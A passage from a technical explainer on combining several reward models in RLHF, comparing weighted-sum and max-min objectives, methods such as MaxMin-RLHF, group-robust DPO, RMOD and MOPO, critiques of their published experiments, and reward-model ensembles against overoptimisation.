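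When β is very small, the policy is unique but very sensitive to the weights. In the long-and-short example at β = 0.01, raising the long-answer group's weight by 0.01 above its hardest value moves the policy from 50% long answers to 88%. This sensitivity is a good reason to adjust the weights during training instead of estimating them once and keeping them fixed.

A developer can also check how good a given set of weights is. Suppose training on weights w has converged. No policy's penalised minimum can exceed the penalised weighted sum that this policy has reached. Its own minimum therefore falls short of the best possible by at most

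Σ wᵢ E[rᵢ] − minᵢ E[rᵢ]

With equal weights, the two groups' rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The true shortfall at β = 0.1 is 0.28. The bound is zero exactly when every reward with positive weight equals the lowest reward.

### Why the expected minimum is different

The expected minimum can also be written as a weighted sum, but its weights can change from one response to the next. All the weight goes on safety if safety scores lowest, and on helpfulness if helpfulness does. A single set of weights gives the same policy only if the weighted sum and the lowest score differ by the same amount for every response to a prompt. That happens if the same reward is always lowest, but not in general. In the earlier A, B and C example, training on the expected minimum produces B 94% of the time, while no fixed weights produce it more than 23% of the time.

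The expected minimum is easier to train for, however. The lowest score is known as soon as the reward models have scored the response, so ordinary PPO can use it as the reward without modification. The methods below are for the minimum of expected rewards or a closely related objective, which requires a way to adjust the weights on the reward models.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues start from comparisons whose annotators belong to unknown groups, so their method has to find the groups before it can favour the worst-off one. It uses expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting a model of each group:

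1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's actual choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

If one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of an annotator's ten choices and another assigns 0.5, the products are 0.028 and 0.001, so the annotator fairly clearly belongs with the first model. With a single comparison, the probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.5, and the method would often assign the annotator to the wrong model. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each annotator and a record of who made each one.

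The number of groups matters more under the max-min rule than in a weighted sum. If a developer asks for one more group and the algorithm splits off five unusual annotators, they barely affect a sum weighted by group size, but the max-min rule ignores size and treats them the same as a group of thousands.

Policy training then repeatedly estimates each group's expected reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and runs a PPO update on that group's reward with the usual KL penalty. Each update therefore gives that group a weight of one and the others zero. If the updates are small, each group's share of them over time acts as its weight. In the long-and-short example at β = 0.1, training would settle near equal expected rewards for the two groups, with the updates split according to the hardest weights, about 43% for the long-answer group and 57% for the other.

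### Changing the weights gradually

A smoother method keeps some weight on every group and changes the weights gradually. We could multiply each group's weight by exp(−η·E[rᵢ]), where E[rᵢ] is the group's expected reward and η is a step size, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Starting from equal weights and expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, one update with η = 1 gives weights of about 0.35 and 0.65, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would set them to 0 and 1 immediately.

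Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this idea to DPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.) Their objective is the largest DPO loss of any group. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Draw a group with probability equal to its share of the data, N_g/N, and draw one of its comparisons.
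2. Compute the DPO loss on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · (N/N_g) · loss).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the same loss, multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g corrects for how rarely training draws from a small group. A group with 10% of the comparisons is drawn a tenth of the time, so each of its losses is multiplied by ten. Because each update multiplies the group's weight, the weight depends on the group's total loss so far, and one badly predicted comparison usually doesn't change it much.

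If the reference model is uniform and the policy's scores are linear in the parameters being trained, as when only the last layer changes, the loss is convex in those parameters and the game has an equilibrium. Ramesh and colleagues don't extend this guarantee to training a whole network.

Their method also includes the group in the prompt, which makes the problem easier than the one MaxMin-RLHF addresses. If the prompt identifies a user who wants short answers, the model can give that user short answers and everybody else long ones. A flexible enough policy can then be best for every group at once, so the weighted sum and the max-min rule agree. Reweighting still affects which groups the model learns well when data and capacity are limited. But when the prompt doesn't identify the group, improving the answers for one group can make them worse for another.

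The group with the largest loss may not be the one with the lowest reward. DPO's loss measures how well the policy's implied reward predicts a group's choices, so a group whose members often contradict one another has a high loss even if the policy serves it as well as possible. Suppose one group chooses the better answer 60% of the time and another 95% of the time. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.69 on both, and the lowest achievable losses are 0.67 and 0.20. The worst-case objective can't go below 0.67, and it reaches that level once the first group is fitted and the second group's loss is 0.67 or less. In principle, that requires almost no training on the second group, even though its preferences are clearer.

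Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective might be "overly conservative" and reduce average performance. They also explore a compromise between worst-case and average loss.

### Robust decoding

Son and colleagues leave the language model's parameters alone and choose the weights as it writes. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), needs a value function for each objective, which predicts the final reward of an unfinished response if the reference model completes it. They train these functions on complete responses from the reference model, using the final reward as the target for every prefix. RMOD then builds a response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens:

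1. Sample K candidate blocks from the reference model.
2. Estimate every objective's value for each candidate.
3. Start from equal weights and update them several times to approximate w* for these candidates.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted value, and return to step 1.

If a block is a whole response, this is best-of-K sampling with weights chosen for each prompt.

RMOD chooses new weights for every prompt, so it solves a slightly different problem from MaxMin-RLHF. Under RMOD, a good result for a group on one prompt can't make up for a bad result on another. But RMOD still averages over responses to each prompt before taking the minimum, so its objective lies between the minimum of the expected rewards over all prompts and the expected minimum reward.

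Step 4 removes the randomness that the derivation relies on. The max-min policy may have to choose at random, but RMOD always takes the top-scoring candidate. In the long-and-short example at β = 0.1, a long answer scores 0.43 and a short one 0.57 under the hardest weights. If both are among the candidates and each block is a whole answer, RMOD picks the short answer every time, and the long-answer group gets nothing. Shorter blocks reduce this problem when a later block can compensate for an earlier one.

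The weight updates in step 3 may also fail to reach the exact hardest weights. Son and colleagues, who write 1/β as λ, report that a small λ spreads the weights evenly and a large λ concentrates them on one objective. The exact hardest weights can do the opposite. In the table above, all the weight is on one group at β = 1, where λ is smallest, and the weights are nearly even at β = 0.1. The results probably differ because the updates start from equal weights and stop after a set number of steps. The steps get smaller as λ does, so the weights hardly move when λ is small.

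The printed update rule also multiplies each objective's adjustment by its current weight. If the values are positive and the updates run long enough, the weights become roughly inversely proportional to the values. Those are the relative weights for the geometric mean (p = 0), not for the minimum, which requires equal values. Anyone implementing RMOD from the paper should drop the extra factor and rescale the weights after each update.

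### MOPO, the projection method

Xiong and Singh's algorithm, multi-objective projection optimisation (MOPO), works for any exponent up to 1. It moves the average rewards towards the target set W introduced earlier. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the weighted sum with the current weights.
2. Estimate its expected rewards, less the KL penalty, and average them with those from all earlier iterations.
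3. Find the point in W closest to this running average.
4. Take the direction from the average to that point, rescale it to add up to one, and use it as the next weights.

After the last iteration, MOPO returns a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random.

At p = 1, the edge of W is straight, so the shortest route from the average to the edge always has the direction α. MOPO therefore trains on the same weighted sum in every iteration, as long as c is high enough that the average stays outside W.

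At p = −∞, the closest point in W is the running average with every reward below c raised to c. The new weights are therefore proportional to how far each average reward falls below c, and they change as the average changes. If the running average is (0.8, 0.2), c = 0.5 gives weights of 0 and 1, and c = 0.9 gives 0.125 and 0.875.

The idea comes from David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states it for a repeated game in which each round's payoff is a vector instead of a number. A player can force the average payoff towards a convex set if, for every half-space containing that set, the player has a strategy whose expected payoff lies in the half-space whatever the opponent does. In MOPO, a half-space is a condition on a weighted sum, which is why solving a series of p =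 1 problems can solve a problem at any lower exponent. The distance to the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Because training a language model in every round would take a lot of compute, Xiong and Singh train one specialist for each reward and use multi-objective decoding with the current weights. They run seven rounds and estimate the rewards from 100 samples. This version averages the weights, rather than the reward vectors, over rounds. They find this more stable, but their convergence theorem covers only the original version.

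### When the worst group keeps changing

A max-min run should switch between groups often near its solution, because the lowest group rewards are almost equal there. Switching is a problem only when each update overshoots. If a developer applies MaxMin-RLHF to the long-and-short example at β = 0.1 but trains to convergence on the worst-off group each time, the first round produces a policy that almost always gives short answers. The long-answer group is then worst off, so the second round produces a policy that almost always gives long answers. The policy keeps alternating this way, and after every round one group's reward is close to zero.

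When training keeps switching between groups, the lowest reward swings widely without rising, and the worst group changes at nearly every update. Smaller policy updates and more gradual weight changes help. Noise in the estimated rewards can also cause switching, so the developer should check whether the differences between groups are larger than the sampling error.

### When one reward can't improve

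If the example also has a third reward that is 0.3 for every answer, no policy can have a minimum above 0.3. At β = 0.1, the max-min policy gives short answers 30% of the time, up from 20% in the reference model. Giving more short answers would not raise the minimum. The hardest weights are 0.95 on the third reward, 0.05 on the short-answer group and zero on the long-answer group. Without the third reward, the short-answer group's reward would have reached 0.5.

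A developer would see one reward taking nearly all the weight, or nearly all the updates, while its value stays flat. Under MaxMin-RLHF, those updates pull the policy back towards the reference model, because the KL penalty still applies when there is no reward to gain. The cause may be a task that is too hard for the model, a reward model that gives every response about the same score, or a zero point that makes one reward look lower than it should.

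One response is to minimise the largest *regret*, which is how far a reward falls short of its best achievable value. Tchebycheff scalarisation uses the same shortfall. The third reward's regret is always zero, so it no longer affects the objective, and without a KL penalty the result is the 50–50 policy again. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related objection to training against the worst plausible version of an uncertain reward model. It argues that "worst-case value is not always the right benchmark" and optimises regret instead.

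Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the regret, which is another advantage of using regret. But it can favour a group that is already well off. If one group gets a reward of 0.8 out of a possible 1 and another gets 0.3 out of a possible 0.35, the first has the larger regret (0.2 against 0.05) and gets priority.

### When the worst-off group is small

The max-min rule ignores how many comparisons each group supplied, which protects minorities from being outvoted but can also train the policy mostly on the least reliable reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out that the error in a group's reward model shrinks only with the square root of that group's own data. If a group supplied 1% of 10,000 comparisons, or 100, its error bound is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. If this group has the lowest reward, most updates train the policy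 on the reward model that is easiest to exploit. In their replication of one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the minority needed about 20% of the data to approach parity with the majority.

This failure is hard to see from the training rewards because the small group's score rises as expected. It shows up when the group's score on held-out comparisons, or as judged by its actual members, stays flat or falls.

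SharedRep-RLHF is meant to reduce the error by using data from all groups to learn each group's reward. A shared layer, fitted to everyone's comparisons, extracts a small number of features that might matter to any group, such as politeness or accuracy. Each group then has only a few weights of its own, which represent how much it cares about each feature. If the groups have nothing in common, the method is no better than separate reward models.

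Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that depends only on the total number of comparisons. This bound can't hold for very small groups. The shared layer is estimated from all the data, but each group's weights have to be estimated from its own members' comparisons, so a group with no comparisons would have undetermined weights.

Their analysis also assumes that rewards are linear in known features with no free constant, which they say is enough to make rewards comparable between groups. But this assumption sets each group's zero only as a modelling convention, so a developer who relies on it could still pick the wrong group as worst off.

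### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

Even when training goes well, the usual theorems may not describe the model that a developer deploys. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the standard argument. They consider objectives that are concave in how often a policy takes each action, as the minimum of expected rewards is. After K rounds, they form a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random. Concavity makes the mixture at least as good as the average of the K policies' values, so if the average shortfall goes to zero, the mixture's does too. (Their convergence rates also require a smooth objective, and the minimum has a kink wherever the lowest reward changes.)

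This argument puts no useful limit on how bad the last policy can be. In the example where training alternated between almost all short answers and almost all long ones, each policy has a minimum near zero, but an even mixture of the two has a minimum of 0.5. MOPO's guarantee is also for a mixture. To deploy a mixture, a developer would have to store every policy and choose one at random for each response. Averaging the policies' parameters gives a different model, which the theorem doesn't cover.

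With a KL penalty, another option is to average the weights and train one final policy on the resulting weighted sum of rewards. If the average weights bring β·log Z to within δ of its minimum, the KL divergence of the max-min policy from the final policy is at most δ/β. This follows from the earlier identity for a single reward, that any policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the best policy.

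When β is small, this can still permit a large error. In the long-and-short example at β = 0.1, equal weights are within 0.022 of the minimum, yet they give 80% long answers instead of 50%. A developer who deploys a single policy should therefore measure that policy's average reward for each group on prompts not used in training.

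## Comparing the trained models

Whether a policy trained on the weighted sum is better than one trained on the minimum can depend on the measure used to compare them. In most published comparisons, the policies also differ in more than the aggregation rule.

### What to measure

A developer should report at least three measures for each policy: the average of each reward, the lowest of those averages, and the share of responses that score below an acceptable minimum on at least one reward. The developer should also compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

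The A, B and C example shows how much these figures can disagree. If we replace the shared β of 0.1 with a separate β for each objective, so that every trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.12, we get:

| Policy | Average rewards | Mean of the two | Lowest average | Responses below 0.3 on either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 67% |
| Weighted sum | 0.70, 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 79% |
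| Expected minimum | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Minimum of expected rewards | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 88% |

Each objective wins on one of the last three measures, so someone who reports only one of them has largely chosen the winner beforehand.

Average scores hide lopsided responses, which make up 88% of the last policy's output. If the scores come from the reward models used in training, their average can also hide overoptimisation, so a developer needs scores from people or from a judge model that wasn't used in training.

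The lowest average has the same problems of scale as the minimum, and it is also biased downward. Suppose two groups both prefer the new policy to the old one 55% of the time, and we estimate each rate from 50 comparisons. Each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the lower of the two will be about 51% on average. With ten such groups, the lowest will average about 44%, and the new policy will seem worse than the old one for that group, even though the group prefers it as often as the others do. One remedy is to identify the worst-off group on half of the test prompts and measure its score on the other half.

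The share of responses below a floor depends on where the floor is. If we lower it from 0.3 to 0.15 in the example, only response C falls below it. The share is then 21% for the weighted sum and 18% for the expected minimum, so most of the difference between them disappears. Differences in quality above the floor also don't affect this measure.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not what changed. The divergence can come entirely from longer answers or a different tone, with no improvement in any reward. A developer can save checkpoints during training and compare those with similar divergences.

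At equal KL divergence, and on the rewards used in training, no policy can beat the optimal weighted-sum policy on the weighted sum or the max-min policy on the lowest average reward. So if one of these two policies beats the other on every reward, the aggregation rule can't be the whole explanation. Training may have stopped too early, the KL divergences or reward models may differ, or the gap may be noise.

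### Max-min training against a pooled reward model

The best-known experiments, published by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, used models that are now old. In the smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A GPT-2 model trained on a pooled reward model wrote positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. One policy could please both groups because each was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

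The larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 played the annotators, who belonged to two groups with different preferences. The team varied how many annotators came from each group, trained a pooled reward model on the mixture, and measured how often it picked the response that each group preferred:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall |
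|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1 the reward model does worse than chance for the minority, so training on it will tend to move the policy away from what the minority wants. The overall figures weight the two groups equally, but a developer who used a test set with the same 10:1 mixture as the training data would measure an accuracy of 0.689, almost the same as at 1:1, and could easily miss the problem.

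The team then trained policies and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original Tulu 2 on 50 prompts, once for each group's preferences. They did this for three pairs of groups, called P1, P2 and P3. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| Group | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 majority | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1 minority | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
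| P2 majority | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2 minority | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3 majority | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3 minority | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

Max-min training did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than pooled training at 10:1. In each pair, pooled training at some other ratio gave the majority a slightly higher win rate than max-min training did, by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

However, the 1:1 column may be a better baseline than the 10:1 column, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe max-min training on users split evenly between the groups. The minority's advantage from max-min training over 1:1 pooling is 8.0 points on P1 but only 2.0 and 2.9 on the other two pairs. With 50 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 10 points. The average advantage is 11.8 points over 10:1 pooling and 4.3 points over 1:1 pooling. If we treat the three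 pairs as independent, the first average is about twice its standard error and the second is less than one standard error.

Max-min also beats 1:1 pooling for both groups in all three pairs. By the check above, the minimum rule alone can't explain this. The two methods differ in how they learn rewards as well as how they combine them, since the baseline has one pooled reward model and max-min has one for each group. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the equally weighted sum of the two separate reward models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from each difference.

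These results are good evidence against fitting one reward model to a lopsided mixture of groups, but weak evidence for preferring the minimum to the weighted sum. They also concern simulated people, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences and then judged whether the policies satisfied them.

### Experiments that use the minimum throughout

The quality of the reward models can matter a lot even when the aggregation rule stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues used max-min training throughout and compared separate reward models with SharedRep-RLHF's reward models, which share features. They varied the proportion of data from the minority and measured the minority's average score on two tasks.

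In the first task, a GPT-2 model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive ones. In the second, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math answered school maths problems. The majority mostly wanted brevity, and the minority mostly wanted the model to ask guiding questions.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews: separate | Reviews: shared | Maths: separate | Maths: shared |
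|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training on the true scores gave the minority 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. Errors in the separate reward models lowered the minority's result on reviews by 0.14, even when the minority supplied 20% of the data. Sharing features between the reward models recovers part of the loss when the minority is small, but on maths it does slightly worse than separate models once the minority supplies 15% of the data.

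The maths column for separate reward models also falls from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority's data increases from 1% to 5%, then rises to 0.32. More data should not have hurt, so this probably reflects variation between training runs. The printed margins of error, 0.002 to 0.004, are far too small to include that variation. The table also omits the majority's scores, so it doesn't show whether the minority was still the worst-off group after training.

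Xiong and Singh also compare two methods with the same aim. In their February 2025 preprint, they test MOPO, their projection method, at p = −∞ against max-min RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. By their own criterion, the better method is the one with the higher minimum:

| Rewards | MOPO | Max-min RLHF | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 | MOPO |
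| Harmlessness, humour | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 | Max-min RLHF |

The preprint's claim of "stable and better performance" for MOPO holds only for the first pair. On harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF has a higher sum than MOPO and a minimum that is higher by 0.049. It is also closer to the target of 1.5 on both rewards (a distance of 0.35, against 0.45 for MOPO).

MOPO is better on both the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards, so again something other than balance must be involved. One candidate is the KL divergence, which the table doesn't give.

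A second set of tests gives two groups different targets, one at p = 0.5 and the other at p = −∞. MOPO comes closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of max-min RLHF in seven of ten settings, but that baseline is trained for a different quantity from the one it is scored on. None of these tests includes a policy trained on the average, so they can't show whether a developer should prefer the minimum to the average.

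### Decoding with the same reward models

Three papers come closer to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule by keeping the reward models fixed and changing only how they are combined. They don't provide much evidence, because one studies decoding, the other two come from a single team and use multiple-choice survey questions, and no model has more than 3 billion parameters.

The decoding study, by Son and colleagues, tests RMOD, which chooses new weights for each block of text. Their "uniform" baseline uses the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, value functions and number of candidate blocks, but keeps the weights equal. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 16 candidates for every block of 16 tokens, RMOD had a worst-case reward of 1.27 and the baseline 1.12. The upper bounds on their KL divergences were almost equal, at 27.7 and 28.1. RMOD had the higher worst-case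 reward in all eight combinations of block size and number of candidates, by 0.07 to 0.17.

The same paper illustrates why the comparison should include KL divergence. A policy fine-tuned on the equally weighted sum had a divergence of 336, much higher than that of either decoding method, but its worst-case reward was lower, at 0.78. Comparing RMOD with this policy instead of with uniform decoding would have made the minimum look far better.

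RMOD's advantage mostly disappears with an independent judge. Son and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately for 1,024 prompts, and counted a response as a win if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the reference model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and uniform decoding 57.6%. The difference of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2 points.

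In another test, they generated K complete responses to each prompt and used the reward models directly to pick one. The table gives the win rates under GPT-4o:

| How to pick the response | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Highest equally weighted sum | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Highest harmlessness | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
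| Highest helpfulness | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

The sum beats the minimum at every K, even though the evaluation measure is itself a worst case. Son and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation of the harmlessness reward model, since picking by that score alone gives worse results beyond K = 4. Harmlessness was usually the lower reward on these prompts, so the minimum relied most on the less reliable reward model. Picking by helpfulness alone does best and almost matches RMOD. The worst case according to the reward models was evidently a poor predictor of the worst case according to GPT-4o.

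RMOD's results with more objectives use the reward models' own scores. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts with five objectives, uniform decoding reduced safety while improving the other four objectives, and RMOD raised safety, the lowest reward. With safety removed, RMOD had the higher worst-case reward and also scored higher on all four remaining objectives. The minimum rule alone shouldn't raise all four, because uniform decoding picks the block with the highest predicted sum. The cause may be errors in the value functions or the effect of early blocks on later ones.

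In the largest test, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations, with up to ten values, such as autonomy, justice and compassion, as objectives. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than uniform decoding for every number of objectives, though both methods did worse as the number grew. Adding the values in reverse order lowered the worst-case reward even with just two objectives, which suggests that a few difficult values caused much of the decline.

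Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses. This cut the KL divergence to 8.5, and the model still won 57.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge. They didn't fine-tune a model on the uniform baseline's responses, so the result doesn't show that the advantage of changing the weights carries over to a trained policy.

### Training with the same reward models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares aggregation rules in training. In its federated set-up, each group keeps its data and returns only scores to a central server. The groups are countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and a small frozen model predicts how people in each country would answer. The policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ranks the possible answers to a survey question. It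 receives a reward from each country for how closely its ranking matches that country's.

The server combines the countries' rewards for each question by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by applying an adaptive rule, and PPO trains on the combined reward. The main measure for rankings is the Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for each answer in the correct position, with more for the top positions.

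The same team repeated the comparison with three policies and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) report this work in *APPA*, which is also the name of their revised adaptive rule. The table gives the Borda scores from both papers for policies trained on that score:

| Policy and groups | Mean over groups: average rule | Mean over groups: minimum rule | Lowest group: average rule | Lowest group: minimum rule |
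|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries (2025) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Gemma, countries (2026) | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.359 | 0.420 |
| Llama, countries (2026) | 0.526 | 0.451 | 0.417 | 0.431 |
| Qwen, countries (2026) | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.353 | 0.409 |
| Gemma, US groups (2026) | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.312 |
| Llama, US groups (2026) | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.270 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, US groups (2026) | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.210 | 0.237 |

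In the 2026 experiments, the minimum rule raised the worst-off group's score all six times, by 0.003 to 0.061, and lowered the mean three times, by up to 0.075. The theory predicts this trade-off, and these results are the best evidence here that the minimum rule helps the worst-off group in a trained policy.

But the first two rows contradict each other. The worst-off country did better under the average rule in 2025 but better under the minimum rule in 2026, even though the team used the same base model, survey and reward both times. Some training settings had changed, including the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning. If such changes can reverse the result, a difference of 0.03 from one run is weak evidence, and neither table reports the spread over repeated runs.

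The maximum rule gives another reason for caution. It rewards the policy only for pleasing whichever country likes its answer best, so it ought to be bad for the worst-off country. In the 2025 ranking experiments, the team trained on three different rewards, and the worst-off country's Borda score was higher under the maximum rule than under the minimum rule every time (0.44 against 0.41, 0.45 against 0.44, and 0.44 against 0.41). Either the countries agree so much that the choice of rule hardly matters, or the differences are mostly noise. (The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's lowest-country score, but in its table 0.61 is the mean and the lowest is 0.45.)

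A second task in the 2026 paper has the policies output probabilities instead of rankings, and the difference between the rules is less clear there. For Gemma and Llama, the worst-off group's score differs by at most 0.013 between the two rules, and the average rule is ahead in three of four cases. The exception is the smallest policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. On the country data, its lowest group score is 0.786 under the minimum rule and only 0.706 under the average rule. Its mean score is also lower under the average rule, at 0.726 against 0.810, and slightly below the 0.730 it had before PPO. Training with the average rule should have raised the mean, which is the rule's objective, so this looks more like a failed training run than an effect of averaging.

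The team also reports a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The index measures equality regardless of how high the rewards are, so rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 score 1, while 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.92, although neither group is worse off in the second case. On the country data for the probability task, the average rule's index is exactly 0.0300 below the minimum rule's for all three policies. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so these figures deserve less weight than the group scores.

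All these scores measure agreement with the frozen models that also supplied the training rewards, so they can't show whether the people in each group would agree that the policy represents them better. Training used the same KL coefficient, 0.05, for each rule, but that doesn't guarantee equal divergences.

APPA, the adaptive rule, usually beats both fixed rules. It improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over the average rule, from 0.359 to 0.461 in the Gemma ranking experiment. The minimum rule reached 0.420 there, so both fixed rules scored below the 0.434 Gemma had before fine-tuning. However, the minimum rule had a higher mean than APPA for Qwen on the US probability task (0.823 against 0.780), and its lowest score was higher than APPA's for Llama and Qwen on the US rankings.

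APPA may succeed because it trains for something closer to what the evaluation measures than the minimum rule does. The evaluation averages each group's scores over questions and then takes the lowest average. The minimum rule in these experiments takes the lowest score for each question, so it trains for the expected minimum. APPA keeps a running average of each group's rewards and gives more weight to groups whose average is low. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. With many groups, APPA's formula is close to a weighted sum whose weights change during training, much like the gradual methods for the minimum of expected rewards. A minimum rule that averaged over questions first would have been a fairer comparison for both APPA and the plain average.

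## When the reward models are estimates of the same thing

In an ensemble, the minimum is used to guard against error, not to ensure fairness. Some of the scores are wrong, and training favors outputs whose scores are too high.

### How an error gets through

Even a reward model whose errors average zero on ordinary responses will overrate a trained policy's responses, because training selects for high scores.

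Suppose a good response has a true reward of 1, and all five members of an ensemble score it correctly, so its mean and minimum are both 1. A bad response has a true reward of 0, and four members score it correctly, but the fifth gives it 6. Its mean is 1.2 and its minimum is 0, so the mean selects the bad response and the minimum selects the good one. Averaging divides the fifth member's error by five, but the mean still selects the bad response if that error is more than five times the difference in true reward.

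The minimum overrates a response only if every member of the ensemble does. If each of five members independently overrates 1% of responses, about 4.9% of responses are overrated by at least one member, but only one in ten billion is overrated by all five.

If at least one reward model doesn't overrate a response, the minimum never exceeds the response's true quality, so a policy is at least as good as its score. Coste and colleagues argue that this condition is enough to prevent overoptimisation, which is slightly too strong, because underrating can mislead training too. If a response with a true quality of 1 has a minimum of 0.2, and a response with a true quality of 0.5 has a minimum of 0.5, training moves the policy from the first to the second, and the score rises while quality falls.

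### The minimum as a penalty for disagreement

Suppose each member's score is the true quality q plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean of the k scores is then q on average. The minimum is lower, and we can calculate by how much. The smallest of k standard normal errors exceeds t only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − Φ(t))^k, where Φ(t) is the probability that one error is below t. Differentiating gives the density of the smallest error, and averaging over that density gives

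E[min] = q − d_k·σ, where d_k = k ∫ x·Φ(x)^(k−1)·φ(x) dx

and φ is the normal density. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the same integral for any rank, along with code to evaluate it. Some values are:

| Members | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum below the mean by | 0.56σ | 0.85σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 2.51σ |

With five members, the minimum therefore subtracts 1.16σ on average. If σ is the same for every response, that average penalty is constant and can't improve the choice of response. The minimum is then worse than the mean, because the mean contains all the information the scores hold about quality, and no other rule picks better responses on average. The minimum is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.67σ against 0.45σ for the mean.

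The minimum is useful when σ varies between responses. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree about familiar responses and disagree about unusual ones, and their largest errors are likely to be where they disagree. Suppose a familiar response is worth 1.0 with σ = 0.2, and an unusual one is worth 1.1 with σ = 0.8. Their expected minimums are 0.77 and 0.17, so the minimum strongly favours the familiar response, even though the unusual one is slightly better.

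The idea is older than its use in RLHF. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied agents that learn from a fixed log of past actions. Each ensemble member predicted the total future reward of an action, and training used the lowest prediction. The resulting penalty was much larger for random actions than for actions in the log, as expected from the calculation.

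Adding reward models to the ensemble makes the mean more accurate, but it also makes the minimum more conservative. A developer who trains on the minimum and goes from five reward models to ten therefore changes the training objective as well as the quality of the estimate.

### Errors that every member shares

The members' errors are rarely independent. If member i's error is c + uᵢ, where c is common to all members and uᵢ is specific to member i, then the mean is q + c plus the average of the uᵢ, and the minimum is q + c plus the smallest uᵢ, so neither rule reduces c.

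For a fixed σ, correlation between the errors makes the mean less accurate and also shrinks the minimum's penalty. With five members:

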